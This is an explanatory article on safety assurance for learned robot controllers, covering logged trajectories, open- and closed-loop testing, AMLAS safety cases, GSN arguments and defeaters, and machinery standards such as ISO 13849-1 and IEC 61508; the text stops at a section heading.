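# Safety assurance for learned controllers in robots and machines: what logged trajectories can show before release

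## Learned controllers, logged trajectories and safety cases

A learned controller is software, trained from data, that turns sensor readings into commands for a machine. Learned controllers steer cars, balance legged robots, fly drones and move robot arms. Before a new version is used near people, somebody has to decide whether it is safe enough. Much of the evidence for that decision comes from logs, which are recordings of what machines sensed and did on earlier runs. Safety assurance is the work of gathering such evidence and arguing from it. The discipline developed around nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways, where engineers could usually write down what each part was supposed to do. Nobody has written this down for the parts that machine learning produces, at least not in a form that an inspector could check against the code.

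### The feedback loop

Control engineers describe a machine in small steps of time. In the notation of Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, the machine at step k is in a state xₖ (its position and speed, say, and whatever stands around it), the controller issues a command uₖ, and the next state follows from both:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

Here f stands for the physics of the machine and its surroundings, and wₖ for disturbances such as a patch of oil on the floor. The controller rarely has the true state, so it maps measurements yₖ and a reference rₖ, such as a destination, to a command uₖ = π(yₖ, rₖ). Control engineers call π a feedback controller and machine-learning researchers call it a policy.

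Feedback is the loop in which a command changes the state, the new state changes the next measurement, and the controller computes its next command from that measurement. If a robot drifts slightly to the left, the drift appears in the next measurement and a good controller corrects it, though a poor one may make it worse.

Classical robotics builds π by hand from separate modules for perception, planning and control, whereas robot learning replaces them with a single policy that maps observations directly to actions (*LeRobot*, 2026). However, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many influential "end-to-end" driving systems keep internal structure, such as maps of occupied space, and train all of it towards the final driving plan.

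### Two ways to train a controller

In imitation learning, the developer records an expert and trains a neural network to copy it. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses recorded pairs of situations and expert actions to train the network to reproduce the expert's action in each situation. The expert can be a person or another controller that computes very good commands but is too slow for use on the machine. In the latter case, the network serves as a fast approximation. The known weakness is that experts seldom get into trouble. Once the network strays from the expert's path, it may enter situations that are rare in its training data, make worse errors there, and stray further, as Guan and colleagues describe.

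Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The developer writes a reward function r, which gives a number for each step, and the software tries out commands and adjusts itself to collect as much reward as it can. Formally it looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

r(x₀, u₀) + γ r(x₁, u₁) + γ² r(x₂, u₂) + …

where γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. Schoellig and colleagues work through a standard exercise, a cart that has to swing a pole upright and balance it. Their reward multiplies three quantities, which are high when the pole is upright, when the cart is near the middle of its track and when the pole is turning slowly. The software learns to do this by pushing left, pushing right or doing nothing, at first largely at random. When the researchers also wanted to keep the cart out of certain parts of the track, they added a separate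 filter that altered unsafe commands as little as possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a constraint will hold, and for the kind that learns without a model of the machine they list the built-in guarantees as "none".

Most of this trial and error takes place in simulation because a physical robot can break things while it learns. Offline reinforcement learning is a variant that learns from a fixed set of existing recordings, without trial and error. Its main problem is distribution shift, where the finished policy may encounter situations or choose actions that rarely appear in the recordings. Developers face the same problem when they use recordings to evaluate a controller.

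### Why there is no specification to check line by line

An inspector can check conventional software against a requirement by finding and reading the code that implements it. A neural network's code is arithmetic over a great many numbers, billions of them in the largest robot models, and no line corresponds to a requirement such as "slow down near people". The network learns what to do from demonstrations or a reward. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, regard both as poor substitutes for a specification. A network can fit its demonstrations too closely and fail on anything else, and a reward can have loopholes that let the network score well by doing something the designer didn't want.

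In Manganaris and colleagues' example of a proper specification, a robot in an office building must keep returning to two offices, must never enter the conference room while it is occupied, and must reach the break room at least once. An engineer can write these requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds always, eventually or until something else happens. A program can then check every possible run of a simplified model of the building and either confirm the specification or return a run that breaks it.

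This works because the model supplies "in the conference room" and "occupied" as plain true-or-false facts. A robot's camera supplies pixels instead. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that safety requirements concern objects, distances and how they change over time, so somebody has to translate between these and the pixels. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The original requirement is that a car 50 metres from a crossing shall identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. For the network, this becomes a rule that no rectangle it draws around a pedestrian may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest rectangle that holds the whole pedestrian. An engineer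 can test that, although the 10% limit is a judgement.

Engineers can therefore still specify how the machine must behave, even where they cannot specify the software's inner workings. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes hard constraints, which must hold at every step, from probabilistic ones, which must hold with at least a stated probability, and soft ones, which the controller can break but is penalised for breaking. Recorded runs can at best support a probabilistic claim, since no finite number of them rules out a violation on the next run. A hard guarantee requires a proof, and it applies only if the proof's assumptions about the machine and its surroundings hold.

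### A warehouse robot and its log

The remaining terms and later calculations are illustrated with a hypothetical warehouse robot that drives among shelves and people under a learned navigation controller. Its developer has logged 10,000 runs of version A of the controller, each 30 seconds long. The controller makes 10 decisions a second, so each run contains 300 decisions and the full log contains 3 million, over about 83 hours of driving. In that time the robot made 4 contacts with people or objects. The developer has now trained version B and wants to release it.

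The record of one run is a trajectory: what the machine sensed, what it did and what followed, in order of time. *RoboFQE* (2026), a method for judging robot policies from old recordings, writes it as

τ = (l, o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁, oₙ)

with l for the instruction, o for observations and a for actions. For the warehouse robot n is 300. The list has no entry for whether the run went well. Sometimes a person has labelled that; otherwise the analyst must infer it, for instance from the last camera image, and the inference can be wrong. Even the figure of 4 contacts depends on some sensor or person having noticed them.

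The logging controller is whichever controller or human operator was in charge during the recording. Here it is version A. The statistical literature also calls the logging policy the behaviour policy, and it calls the policy under evaluation the target policy or evaluation policy (*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, 2026). According to *RoboFQE*, real logs, unlike the warehouse log, often pool runs by human teleoperators, scripted controllers and earlier versions of the policy, and the probability of each recorded action is unknown. For this reason Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, want every recorded episode to identify the policy that produced it. If an operator took over halfway through an uneventful run, the result can't be credited to the controller alone.

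The release candidate is the exact version of software and hardware whose release is in question. "Version B" therefore refers to all of that software and hardware, not just a file of network weights. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, divide the system that performs a robot's tasks into its learned models and a "harness" of everything else, including recovery logic and interface code. They track both because either can contain a capability. In *RoboLineage* (2026), a record-keeping system for robot policies, each evaluation trial is linked to the candidate policy, its parent, the frozen training data, the task and the robot's profile.

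This matters because a fault in one part can make another part act wrongly. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The perception software had misclassified the situation, and the planning software then began to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. If the warehouse developer moves the camera on version B after testing, version B is no longer the candidate that was tested.

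The operating domain is the stated set of conditions in which the machine is meant to work, including the place, task, speed, lighting or weather, and people present. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) contends that safety cannot be argued without a context, and gives an ordinary house brick as an example. Even small differences in context can matter. Hawkins and colleagues mention software that predicted deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care, and its results were highly sensitive to each hospital's admission rules. Likewise, a warehouse log from the day shift may be a poor guide to the night shift, when the lights are low and cleaners are in the aisles.

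### Open loop and closed loop

A developer can test version B in two basic ways. In an open-loop comparison, the developer feeds B the recorded inputs from version A's runs and compares B's commands with A's logged commands. This takes few resources and is repeatable, but B's commands don't affect its next input, which always follows from what A did. In a closed-loop test, B's commands move a simulated or real robot and so change what B senses next.

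Suppose that at one step B steers slightly closer to a shelf than A did. In the open-loop comparison, the next recorded image still comes from A's position, so the deviation does not carry over. If B steers the same way at every step, the comparison shows 300 small, harmless differences. In the closed loop they add up, and the robot may scrape the shelf. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that, for cars, open-loop evaluation cannot measure accumulating errors, the ability to recover from them or the reactions of others nearby. Guan and colleagues explain in statistical terms that the open-loop score measures a policy in the situations the expert encountered, while the closed-loop score measures it in the situations the policy itself creates.

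The open-loop comparison can also penalize B for a good route, such as passing a pallet on the left where A passed on the right. Most closed-loop tests run in simulation, so their results depend on how well the simulator imitates the floor, the sensors and the people.

The central difficulty is that a release decision concerns a different controller from the one that produced the log. Version A's 10,000 runs record A's choices, where those choices led, and how workers reacted to A driving past them. If version B takes corners more tightly, the log may contain no case of a worker meeting a robot that does so, and another 10,000 runs of A would not necessarily supply one. If B were identical to A, the log would be direct evidence about B. But the developer presumably built B to behave differently, and the more it differs, the more the evidence depends on some further reason to apply the old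 results to it. Statistical methods can supply part of that reason, but Gao and colleagues conclude that these methods cannot validate behaviour that the logged data does not support.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A developer sets out such reasons in a safety case. Kelly says a safety case should argue, clearly and completely enough to withstand challenge, that the system is "acceptably safe" for use in a stated context. He says "acceptably" because absolute safety is unobtainable. A safety case has a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. Kelly had reviewed a number of safety cases and found that the argument was the part people left out. They supplied hundreds of pages of analysis without explaining how it bore on safety. In his view, a safety case needs evidence to support the argument and an argument to explain what the evidence shows.

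For the warehouse robot, the claim might be that version B is acceptably safe in these aisles, at this speed, among these workers. The evidence would include A's log and some closed-loop tests of B. The safety case also needs an argument for why A's runs are evidence about B, which is easy to omit because 10,000 runs look impressive on their own. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces this structure of claim, evidence and argument to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s called the connecting reason a "warrant" and also asked for rebuttals, the circumstances in which the claim might be false. Safety arguments of this kind are inductive, so they make a claim more probable but do not prove it.

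Hawkins also shows that a safety claim means little until its terms are defined. His example, for a pump that gives patients insulin, is "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use". "Infusion pump" means the device described in a particular design document, "routine use" means use according to the user's guide for listed conditions, and "adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable.

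The safety case began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and developers are supposed to maintain it from the start of a system's development until the system is retired. The practice spread in response to disasters, including the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Kelly writes that it shifted responsibility to operators, who previously complied with the regulator's rules and now have to argue that their systems are safe.

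Safety cases have a mixed record. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, called its safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool", but he also concluded that a careful one would have saved the aircraft. Nancy Leveson, the best-known critic of safety cases, objects that they invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. Hawkins accepts the criticism and wants developers to search for ways the safety claim could fail while they are still building the argument for it. If anything, logs make the bias worse, because a developer with millions of recorded decisions can nearly always find a favourable subset.

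### Verification and validation

Two words that sound alike divide the work of checking. Verification asks whether the system meets its stated requirements. Validation asks whether those are the right requirements for the real use. AMLAS puts them in different stages. Engineers first validate the requirements for the learned component against the safety needs of the whole system and the environment it will work in, and only later verify the trained model against those requirements. (Machine-learning engineers also say "validation" for scoring a model on held-out data during development, which is a separate matter.)

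In the pedestrian example, verification means checking that the rectangles on test images are within the 10% limit. Validation means asking whether a 10% error still lets the car stop in time, and whether 50 metres is far enough on a wet road. A network can pass verification and still be dangerous because a number in the specification is wrong. Formal proof has the same limitation, since it is the strictest form of verification and shows only that the system satisfies the specification as written.

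Developers can use logs to check whether a controller meets a safety requirement and whether the requirement is adequate. Suppose the warehouse robot must always stop at least half a metre from a person. The developer can check this distance in each closed-loop run of version B. But suppose one of version A's 4 contacts was with a ladder that stuck out a metre in front of the worker carrying it on his shoulder. The robot met the requirement because it stayed at least half a metre from the worker, but it still hit the ladder, which is a good reason to rewrite the requirement.

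## How a safety case is built from trajectory data

AMLAS, the source of the pedestrian example, is the University of York's method for building a safety case for a machine-learned component while engineers are still developing it. At each of its six stages, the engineers produce requirements, data or test results for later stages and fill in part of a template argument for the safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the stages for camera software that must recognise stop signs for a self-driving car.

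### The six stages of AMLAS

In the scoping stage, the engineers work out which of the whole car's safety requirements the learned component must meet. A car that misses a stop sign may drive into a junction, so the software must detect any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the video frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, because needless braking can cause a rear-end collision. AMLAS assumes that the safety analysis of the whole car was correct, which must be proved in the safety case for the whole car.

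In the requirements stage, engineers then translate the allocated requirements into something they can measure on a model. In the example, this is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in all the expected levels of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign. Mean average precision is a standard score for object detectors that combines missed objects, false detections and errors of position. A combined score can hide the error that matters most, so the engineers have to show that a model scoring 0.90 also meets the original requirements. Hawkins and colleagues note that reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is far more dangerous than reading it as 30, although each counts as one error.

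In the data stage, the engineers use the measurable requirements to produce three separate datasets: development data for training, internal test data for the developers' own checks, and verification data for a later independent check. They also record why they think the data is good enough. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that don't exist on British roads. It also finds too few images with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones.

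The learning stage uses the first two datasets. The developers train many candidate models, score them on the internal test data, and pass one on with a log of their design decisions. In the verification stage, engineers test that model on the verification data, which the developers must not have used. Under University of York guidance, the tests should also cover every defined operating scenario. Paterson and colleagues want difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, to be more common in the verification data than in ordinary service. The pass rate on such data therefore doesn't estimate how often the component will succeed in service.

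Finally, in the deployment stage, engineers install the model on the real machine and check that it still meets the original requirements. For example, if the car's small computer needs to store the network's numbers at lower precision, the engineers rerun the verification tests on that computer. They also have to plan how to detect, after release, when the component is working outside the conditions they assumed. If any stage fails, the team may have to return to an earlier one.

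Engineers have applied AMLAS to software that recommends drug doses for sepsis, a pedestrian emergency-braking system and a wildfire alert system. The MAA (2025), which regulates British military aviation, lists AMLAS among the guidance that applicants can consider for certified aircraft. AMLAS covers only the learned component, so users have to combine it with guidance for the whole system, such as *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). Paterson and colleagues concede that nobody has settled how to define precise safety metrics for a learned component or how to justify its data from a safety perspective. Developers who follow AMLAS have to write down reasons for their choice of metrics and data, but those reasons may still be poor.

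### What changes for reinforcement learning

AMLAS was designed mainly for supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. A controller trained by reinforcement learning produces its own data by acting, and that data changes as the controller improves, so engineers have no finished dataset to inspect before training. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt the method to this case as AMLAS-RL. Bragg and Habli's earlier paper, *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (2018), sketched a high-level safety argument but did not provide a process for each stage of development.

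The largest change is in the data stage, where three plans replace the three datasets. A training plan sets out how the controller will learn, including the choice of simulator and the rule for ending each attempt. An internal test plan describes how the developers will evaluate the trained controller. A separate team writes the verification plan, which focuses on whether and when the controller fails. The developers do not see this plan while they are building the system, because they might otherwise tune the controller to its tests.

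The four properties that AMLAS requires of data now apply to whatever generates the trajectories, usually a simulator. The simulator must reproduce the real dynamics (accuracy), cover the operating domain (completeness), and produce sensor readings that resemble those of the real machine (relevance). The training plan must make the controller explore widely and revisit situations where necessary (balance).

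The requirements also change. An expert can label a picture "stop sign" but can seldom label a single wheel command "safe", because its safety depends on what comes before and after. Imrie and colleagues therefore judge whole sequences, which makes the requirements for the controller resemble those for the machine. They also warn against using the reward to measure safety, because it may contain loopholes. For instance, a delivery vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load.

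The developers write the reward function in the learning stage, but the reward influences which situations the controller visits. It therefore affects the data properties that the team was supposed to settle one stage earlier. Imrie and colleagues leave this overlap between the stages to future work.

### The delivery vehicle

The worked example is a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that must carry goods to a destination. For each mission, the simulator randomly places the vehicle, the destination, one obstacle and eight unsafe zones. The zones represent anything that might damage the goods, such as radiation. The controller receives 48 range readings, 16 each for the destination, the zones and the obstacle, and sets the speed of each wheel. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per timestep, whatever it does.

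The safety requirements are:

- The vehicle reaches the destination before its energy runs out with probability at least 0.6.
- It spends no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones.
- It collides with the obstacle with probability at most 0.1.

The limit of 20 comes from a hazard study, which found that about 20 timesteps in total could put the goods at substantial risk. The collision limit is very loose. It would allow 1,000 collisions in 10,000 missions, while the warehouse robot made 4 contacts in 10,000 runs. A limit this loose is acceptable for demonstrating a method, but a real safety case would have to justify it.

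The developers planned an initial 500 training episodes, with a reward for moving closer to the destination and penalties for collisions and time in unsafe zones. They then ran 1,000 trials. The verification team ran 500 trials with random placement and another 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

It also ran 5,000 trials to build a simplified model of the missions. Each state of this model records whether the vehicle is travelling, in an unsafe zone, crashed or at its destination, along with its remaining energy and its distances from the obstacle and the zones. The probabilities of moving between states come from the trials. A model-checking program then calculates how likely the modelled vehicle is to reach its destination and how likely it is to crash.

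| Evidence | Reached destination | Average timesteps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | at least 60% | no more than 20 in a mission | at most 10% |
| Developers' 1,000 trials | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| 500 random verification trials | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| 250 trials started near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Model checking, from 5,000 trials | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

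Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle meets its requirements in general, but that when it starts near the obstacle it fails those on arrivals and on time spent in unsafe zones. They advise returning to the data stage to reconsider the plans, so the vehicle does not reach deployment. The separate verification plan exposed a problem that the developers' random trials had missed.

### Where the vehicle's argument is weak

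The passing results are weaker evidence than Imrie and colleagues take them to be. The vehicle may well meet the requirement, but these trials do not demonstrate that it does. For the 1,000 trials, the 95% interval around the 60.2% success rate runs from about 57% to 63%. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59%, which would fail the requirement, would score 60.2% or better in nearly a quarter of such test series. The 500 verification trials leave a wider interval, from about 57% to 65%. Even a 60.4% success rate over 5,000 trials would not exclude a true rate slightly below 60%.

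The same caution applies to the failure near the obstacle, where the vehicle succeeded in 144 of 250 trials (57.6%). The interval also includes 60%, so this result alone doesn't prove that the true rate is too low. It still counts against release because the developer has to show that the requirement holds. The collision figures are better. The whole interval lies below 10% in the 500 random trials, but it extends past 10% near the obstacle, where there were 19 collisions in 250 trials.

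The evidence on unsafe zones has a different fault. The requirement limits the time in each mission, but the results give an average over missions. If nine missions spend 10 timesteps in unsafe zones and a tenth spends 70, the average is 16 even though one mission has gone far over the limit. The developers' figures make such a spread plausible. About 60% of their trials reached the destination and 8% ended in a collision, so roughly 32% must have run out of energy. The successful missions finished with 161 units left on average, which means they took about 89 timesteps, while those that ran out of energy lasted all 250 and had far more time to enter unsafe zones. The average of 23.48 near the obstacle does show a violation, because an average above 20 means that at least one mission exceeded 20.

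The developers could have counted directly from the trajectories how many missions were above 20 and how many met every requirement. As it stands, a vehicle that reached its destination after 60 timesteps in unsafe zones counts as a success. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, criticises completion rates for mixing safe successes with those achieved through unsafe behaviour.

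Errors in the printed formulas weaken the model checking. The definitions assign 2 to a collision and 3 to arrival, but the formulas to be checked swap them. Taken literally, they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions and to arrive in at most 10%. The reward formula also has a sign error. It subtracts a negative cost, so a collision would add 10 to the reward. The software probably used the intended versions, since a vehicle that had learned to seek collisions would be very unlikely to crash in only 5% of trials, but a reviewer with only the document could not be sure. The developers' collision rate of 7.56% is also odd, because it would mean 75.6 collisions in 1,000 trials.

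The model may also be a poor description of the vehicle, even though the program's calculation is exact for the model. Its states leave out the distance to the destination, so it treats a vehicle about to arrive like one with most of the journey ahead if their energy and other distances match. The model's probabilities also come from more trials in the same simulator, so the calculation is not independent evidence.

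### The argument in Goal Structuring Notation

Weaknesses like these are easier to find when the argument is on one page. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), set out in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), is a widely used way of drawing safety arguments. The main claim, called a goal, is at the top. Arrows lead down through smaller goals to the evidence, called solutions, and each kind of element has its own shape. A diamond under an element marks an argument that still needs work.

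AMLAS supplies a GSN pattern for each stage, with blanks for the details of the system. A reason why an argument might be wrong is called a defeater. In a drone example, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, attach one to the claim that the drone can fly safely in the current wind: there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. They draw defeaters as red boxes beside the argument. For the delivery vehicle, part of the diagram might contain the following:

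| GSN element | Content | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (rectangle) | The controller meets its safety requirements in the stated environment | It misses two of them when it starts near the obstacle |
| Context (rounded rectangle) | One obstacle and eight unsafe zones, placed at random | Real missions may start near obstacles more often |
| Assumption (ellipse) | The simulator reproduces the vehicle and its surroundings | Real wheels slip and real sensors fail |
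| Strategy (parallelogram) | Argue for each requirement separately | Few missions may meet all of them together |
| Smaller goal (rectangle) | The vehicle arrives with probability at least 0.6 | |
| Solution (circle) | 60.8% success in 500 trials | The true rate may be below 60% |
| Smaller goal (rectangle) | No mission spends more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones | |
| Solution (circle) | An average of 15.51 timesteps in 500 trials | An average does not limit any single mission |

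*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. The average of 23.48 timesteps near the obstacle rebuts the claim that no mission exceeds 20. The wide interval around 60.8% only undercuts the claim about arrivals, and more trials might remove the doubt. When a claim is rebutted, the developer has to change either the claim or the vehicle. For instance, the developer could exclude starts near obstacles from the operating domain and show that the vehicle never starts there.

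The diagram for the warehouse robot would need another goal, because the log comes from version A rather than from the controller under test, as it did in the delivery example. The goal might read "version A's runs are representative of what version B will do and encounter", and its defeaters include every way in which B drives differently. If the developer leaves this goal out, A's log appears as a solution directly beneath a claim about B, and a reviewer can immediately see that a step is missing.

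### A published safety case: the Quanser QCar

Complete safety cases for learned controllers are rarely public, partly because they reveal how a product works. *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) presents one as an example for researchers. It covers the QCar, a scale-model car that Quanser makes for teaching and research. Other researchers had already used reinforcement learning to train a controller to drive the car through a four-way crossing without traffic lights. The indoor crossing contained up to four cars and nothing else. The other cars drove either cautiously or aggressively, and the controller had no information about which.

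Sivakumar began with a hazard analysis like those used in the car industry, which produced the goals of preventing collisions with other vehicles and preventing unintended acceleration. She then applied the scoping, requirements and deployment stages of AMLAS, producing ten documents and three GSN arguments. She omitted the data, learning and verification stages, reasoning that the controller had already been developed, trained and tested. However, those stages require an AMLAS user to show that the training data was adequate and that an independent team tested the result.

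One requirement is that the car avoid collisions with a success rate of at least 96%. The supporting evidence is the original researchers' results from four scenarios, in all of which the cars crossed safely. But a controller that crashed in one crossing out of five would still complete four crossings without a crash about 41% of the time. The same four scenarios are also used to validate the requirements and to show that the finished car works, so most of the safety case depends on one small set of runs.

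The wording of the requirements leaves another gap. The car must slow down *if it detects* another car in the collision area, so a car that fails to detect the other one and drives into it has not broken this rule. The hazard analysis also identified unintended acceleration, but none of the requirements deals with it specifically. Sivakumar treats both goals as ways of avoiding collisions.

She concludes that engineers can use AMLAS as a foundation for the safety case of a finished component. Her example supports this only as far as writing the document. It also shows a drawback of starting late, because the writer of the safety case has to rely on whatever tests someone else ran. Imrie and colleagues draw the same contrast with their own method, which they intend for use throughout development.

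### Confirmation bias and the search for defeaters

Leveson and other critics of safety cases warn about authors who start from a working system and look for evidence to support each claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) raises the same worry about AI companies that write safety cases for their own systems, because they may aim to demonstrate safety rather than assess it impartially. It accepts that developers will make the strongest argument for safety they can, and proposes adding a negative part to the safety case, a systematic search for information that calls any part of the argument into question.

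*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for stricter safety cases, describes competent outside reviewers as a good defence against confirmation bias, but notes that they usually arrive when the case is nearly finished. It therefore recommends that developers search for defeaters throughout and document the search, much as safety engineers already keep a log of hazards. Somebody may also write a countercase, a full argument that the system is *not* safe. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* lists personal bias as a possible defeater of the assessor's judgement.

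*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of publications and frequently found partial safety cases that did not mention defeaters. The search produced six usable arguments, including some from the same researchers. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and found that developers record defeaters inconsistently, often without saying who raised a doubt or why somebody dismissed it. They propose a standard card for each defeater that records what it is, who found it and when, where it applies, why it matters and how the developer dealt with it. They have tried the cards on only two systems, so it is too early to say whether the cards improve safety decisions.

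I think the delivery vehicle is a fair test of the reply to the critics, and the result is mixed.

The independent verification team found a weakness near the obstacle that the developers' trials had missed. Yet the published analysis still treats 60.2% as a pass and an average as a limit, and it contains the swapped formulas. Independent reviewers have a reason to look for faults, but they also need the statistical skill to recognise them. Once the developers know about the 250 trials near the obstacle, they can train for exactly those starts, and a pass on the same trials would then be weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt.

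## What standards and law require

A company that sells a real machine starts from requirements that other people have written, unlike the engineers in the delivery example, who chose their own collision limit. Some of these requirements are standards from ISO (the International Organization for Standardization), IEC (its counterpart for electrical equipment) or the American body UL. Standards are voluntary unless a law, a customer or an insurer requires them. In the European Union, a manufacturer that follows a standard officially listed under a regulation can presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A technical report (TR) only gives information, while a technical specification (TS) or publicly available specification (PAS) contains requirements backed by less agreement than those in a full standard.

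| Instrument | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13849-1 | Safety-related parts of machine control systems | Standard, 2023 edition |
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in any industry | Standard, 2010 edition, under revision |
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Industrial robots and their workplaces | Standard, 2025 edition |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance | In preparation |
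| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and safety functions | Technical report, 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Successor to TR 5469, in three parts | Part 3 was a committee draft in April 2026 |
| Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Machinery sold in the EU | Law, applies from 20 January 2027 |
| ISO 26262 | Faults in vehicle electronics | Standard, 2018 edition |
| ISO 21448 | Vehicle hazards that need no fault | Standard, 2022 |
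| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Specification, 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Standard, 2023 edition |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Approval of automated driving systems | In force on 30 January 2027 at the earliest |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Automated driving systems | Adopted 24 June 2026, binding only through national rules |

### Machinery: a failure rate for each safety function

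Machinery standards focus on safety functions, such as the protective stop that halts a robot when a laser scanner detects a person in its path. Engineers use ISO 13849-1 to decide how reliable each function must be and to show that it is. The standards contain little about how a robot decides where to go.

Designers first rate the risk that a safety function has to reduce. They consider whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed to the hazard seldom or often, and whether they could usually get out of the way. These ratings determine which of five performance levels the function needs. If a warehouse robot could break a worker's leg, drives among people all day and is slow enough for them to step aside, its protective stop needs level d, or level e if they could not step aside.

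| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At worst, one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 330,000 hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |

A million hours is about 114 years of continuous running for one robot, but a fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year runs four million hours every year. If each robot has a stop function that fails dangerously 5 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, the owner can expect two such failures a year. A dangerous failure means the stop would not work when needed. It injures someone only if a person gets in the way before anybody notices the fault.

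Engineers usually calculate such rates rather than observe them directly. The calculation uses component failure data, whether a second channel can take over, and the share of faults that self-tests catch. When a function needs every part to work, its failure rate is the sum of the parts' rates. If the scanner contributes 2 × 10⁻⁷ failures an hour, the safety electronics 5 × 10⁻⁸ and the brakes 1 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the range for level d.

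This arithmetic suits circuits and relays, which break at roughly random times. Software does not wear out, so ISO 13849-1 gives it no failure rate and instead sets rules for how engineers specify, write, review and test it. A neural network fits neither treatment well. If it overlooks a crouching worker in dim light, it will probably overlook the next one too, and a reviewer has no faulty line of code to find. Suppose a supplier runs a person-detecting network on the hardware above and the network misses one person in a thousand. The calculated rate would still be 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, even though the supplier would have failed the software rules.

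Logged trajectories cannot realistically establish level d either. Even with no dangerous failures, a developer needs about 3 million hours of representative operation to be 95% confident that the dangerous failure rate is below one in a million hours, and the warehouse log covers 83 hours. The robot's 4 contacts do not automatically count as failures of the stop function. The scanner, electronics and brakes may all have worked as designed when the robot hit the ladder. Logs are more useful in the risk assessment, because they record how often people come near the robot and how readily they step aside. Engineers can also compare logged stopping distances with the ones they assumed.

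### Evidence from past use under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and many industries have derived their own standards from it. It defines four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to SIL 4). For functions that operate often or continuously, SIL 2 covers the same range of failure rates as performance level d. One table in the standard marks artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. That entry concerns a narrow technique and is older than today's neural networks, but the 2010 edition has no route designed for learned software.

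It does have a route for equipment with a good service record, known as "proven in use". A developer who wants to rely on past operation has to satisfy conditions that amount to the following:

- The equipment has a restricted and clearly specified function.
- The record belongs to the specific configuration in question.
- The earlier conditions of use were the same as the intended ones, or sufficiently close, and engineers have analysed any differences.
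- People or instruments reliably detected and reported failures during that use.
- The evidence shows that dangerous design faults are unlikely enough for the required SIL.

Version A of the warehouse controller would struggle to meet most of these conditions. Driving among people is hardly a restricted function, some contacts may not have been logged, and 83 hours is far too short. Version B fails the second condition regardless of the hours, because A's record belongs to a different configuration. Retraining changes weights throughout a network, so a developer cannot easily argue that most of the old software is still there, as one might after a small repair to ordinary code.

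### Robot arms and robots that can fall over

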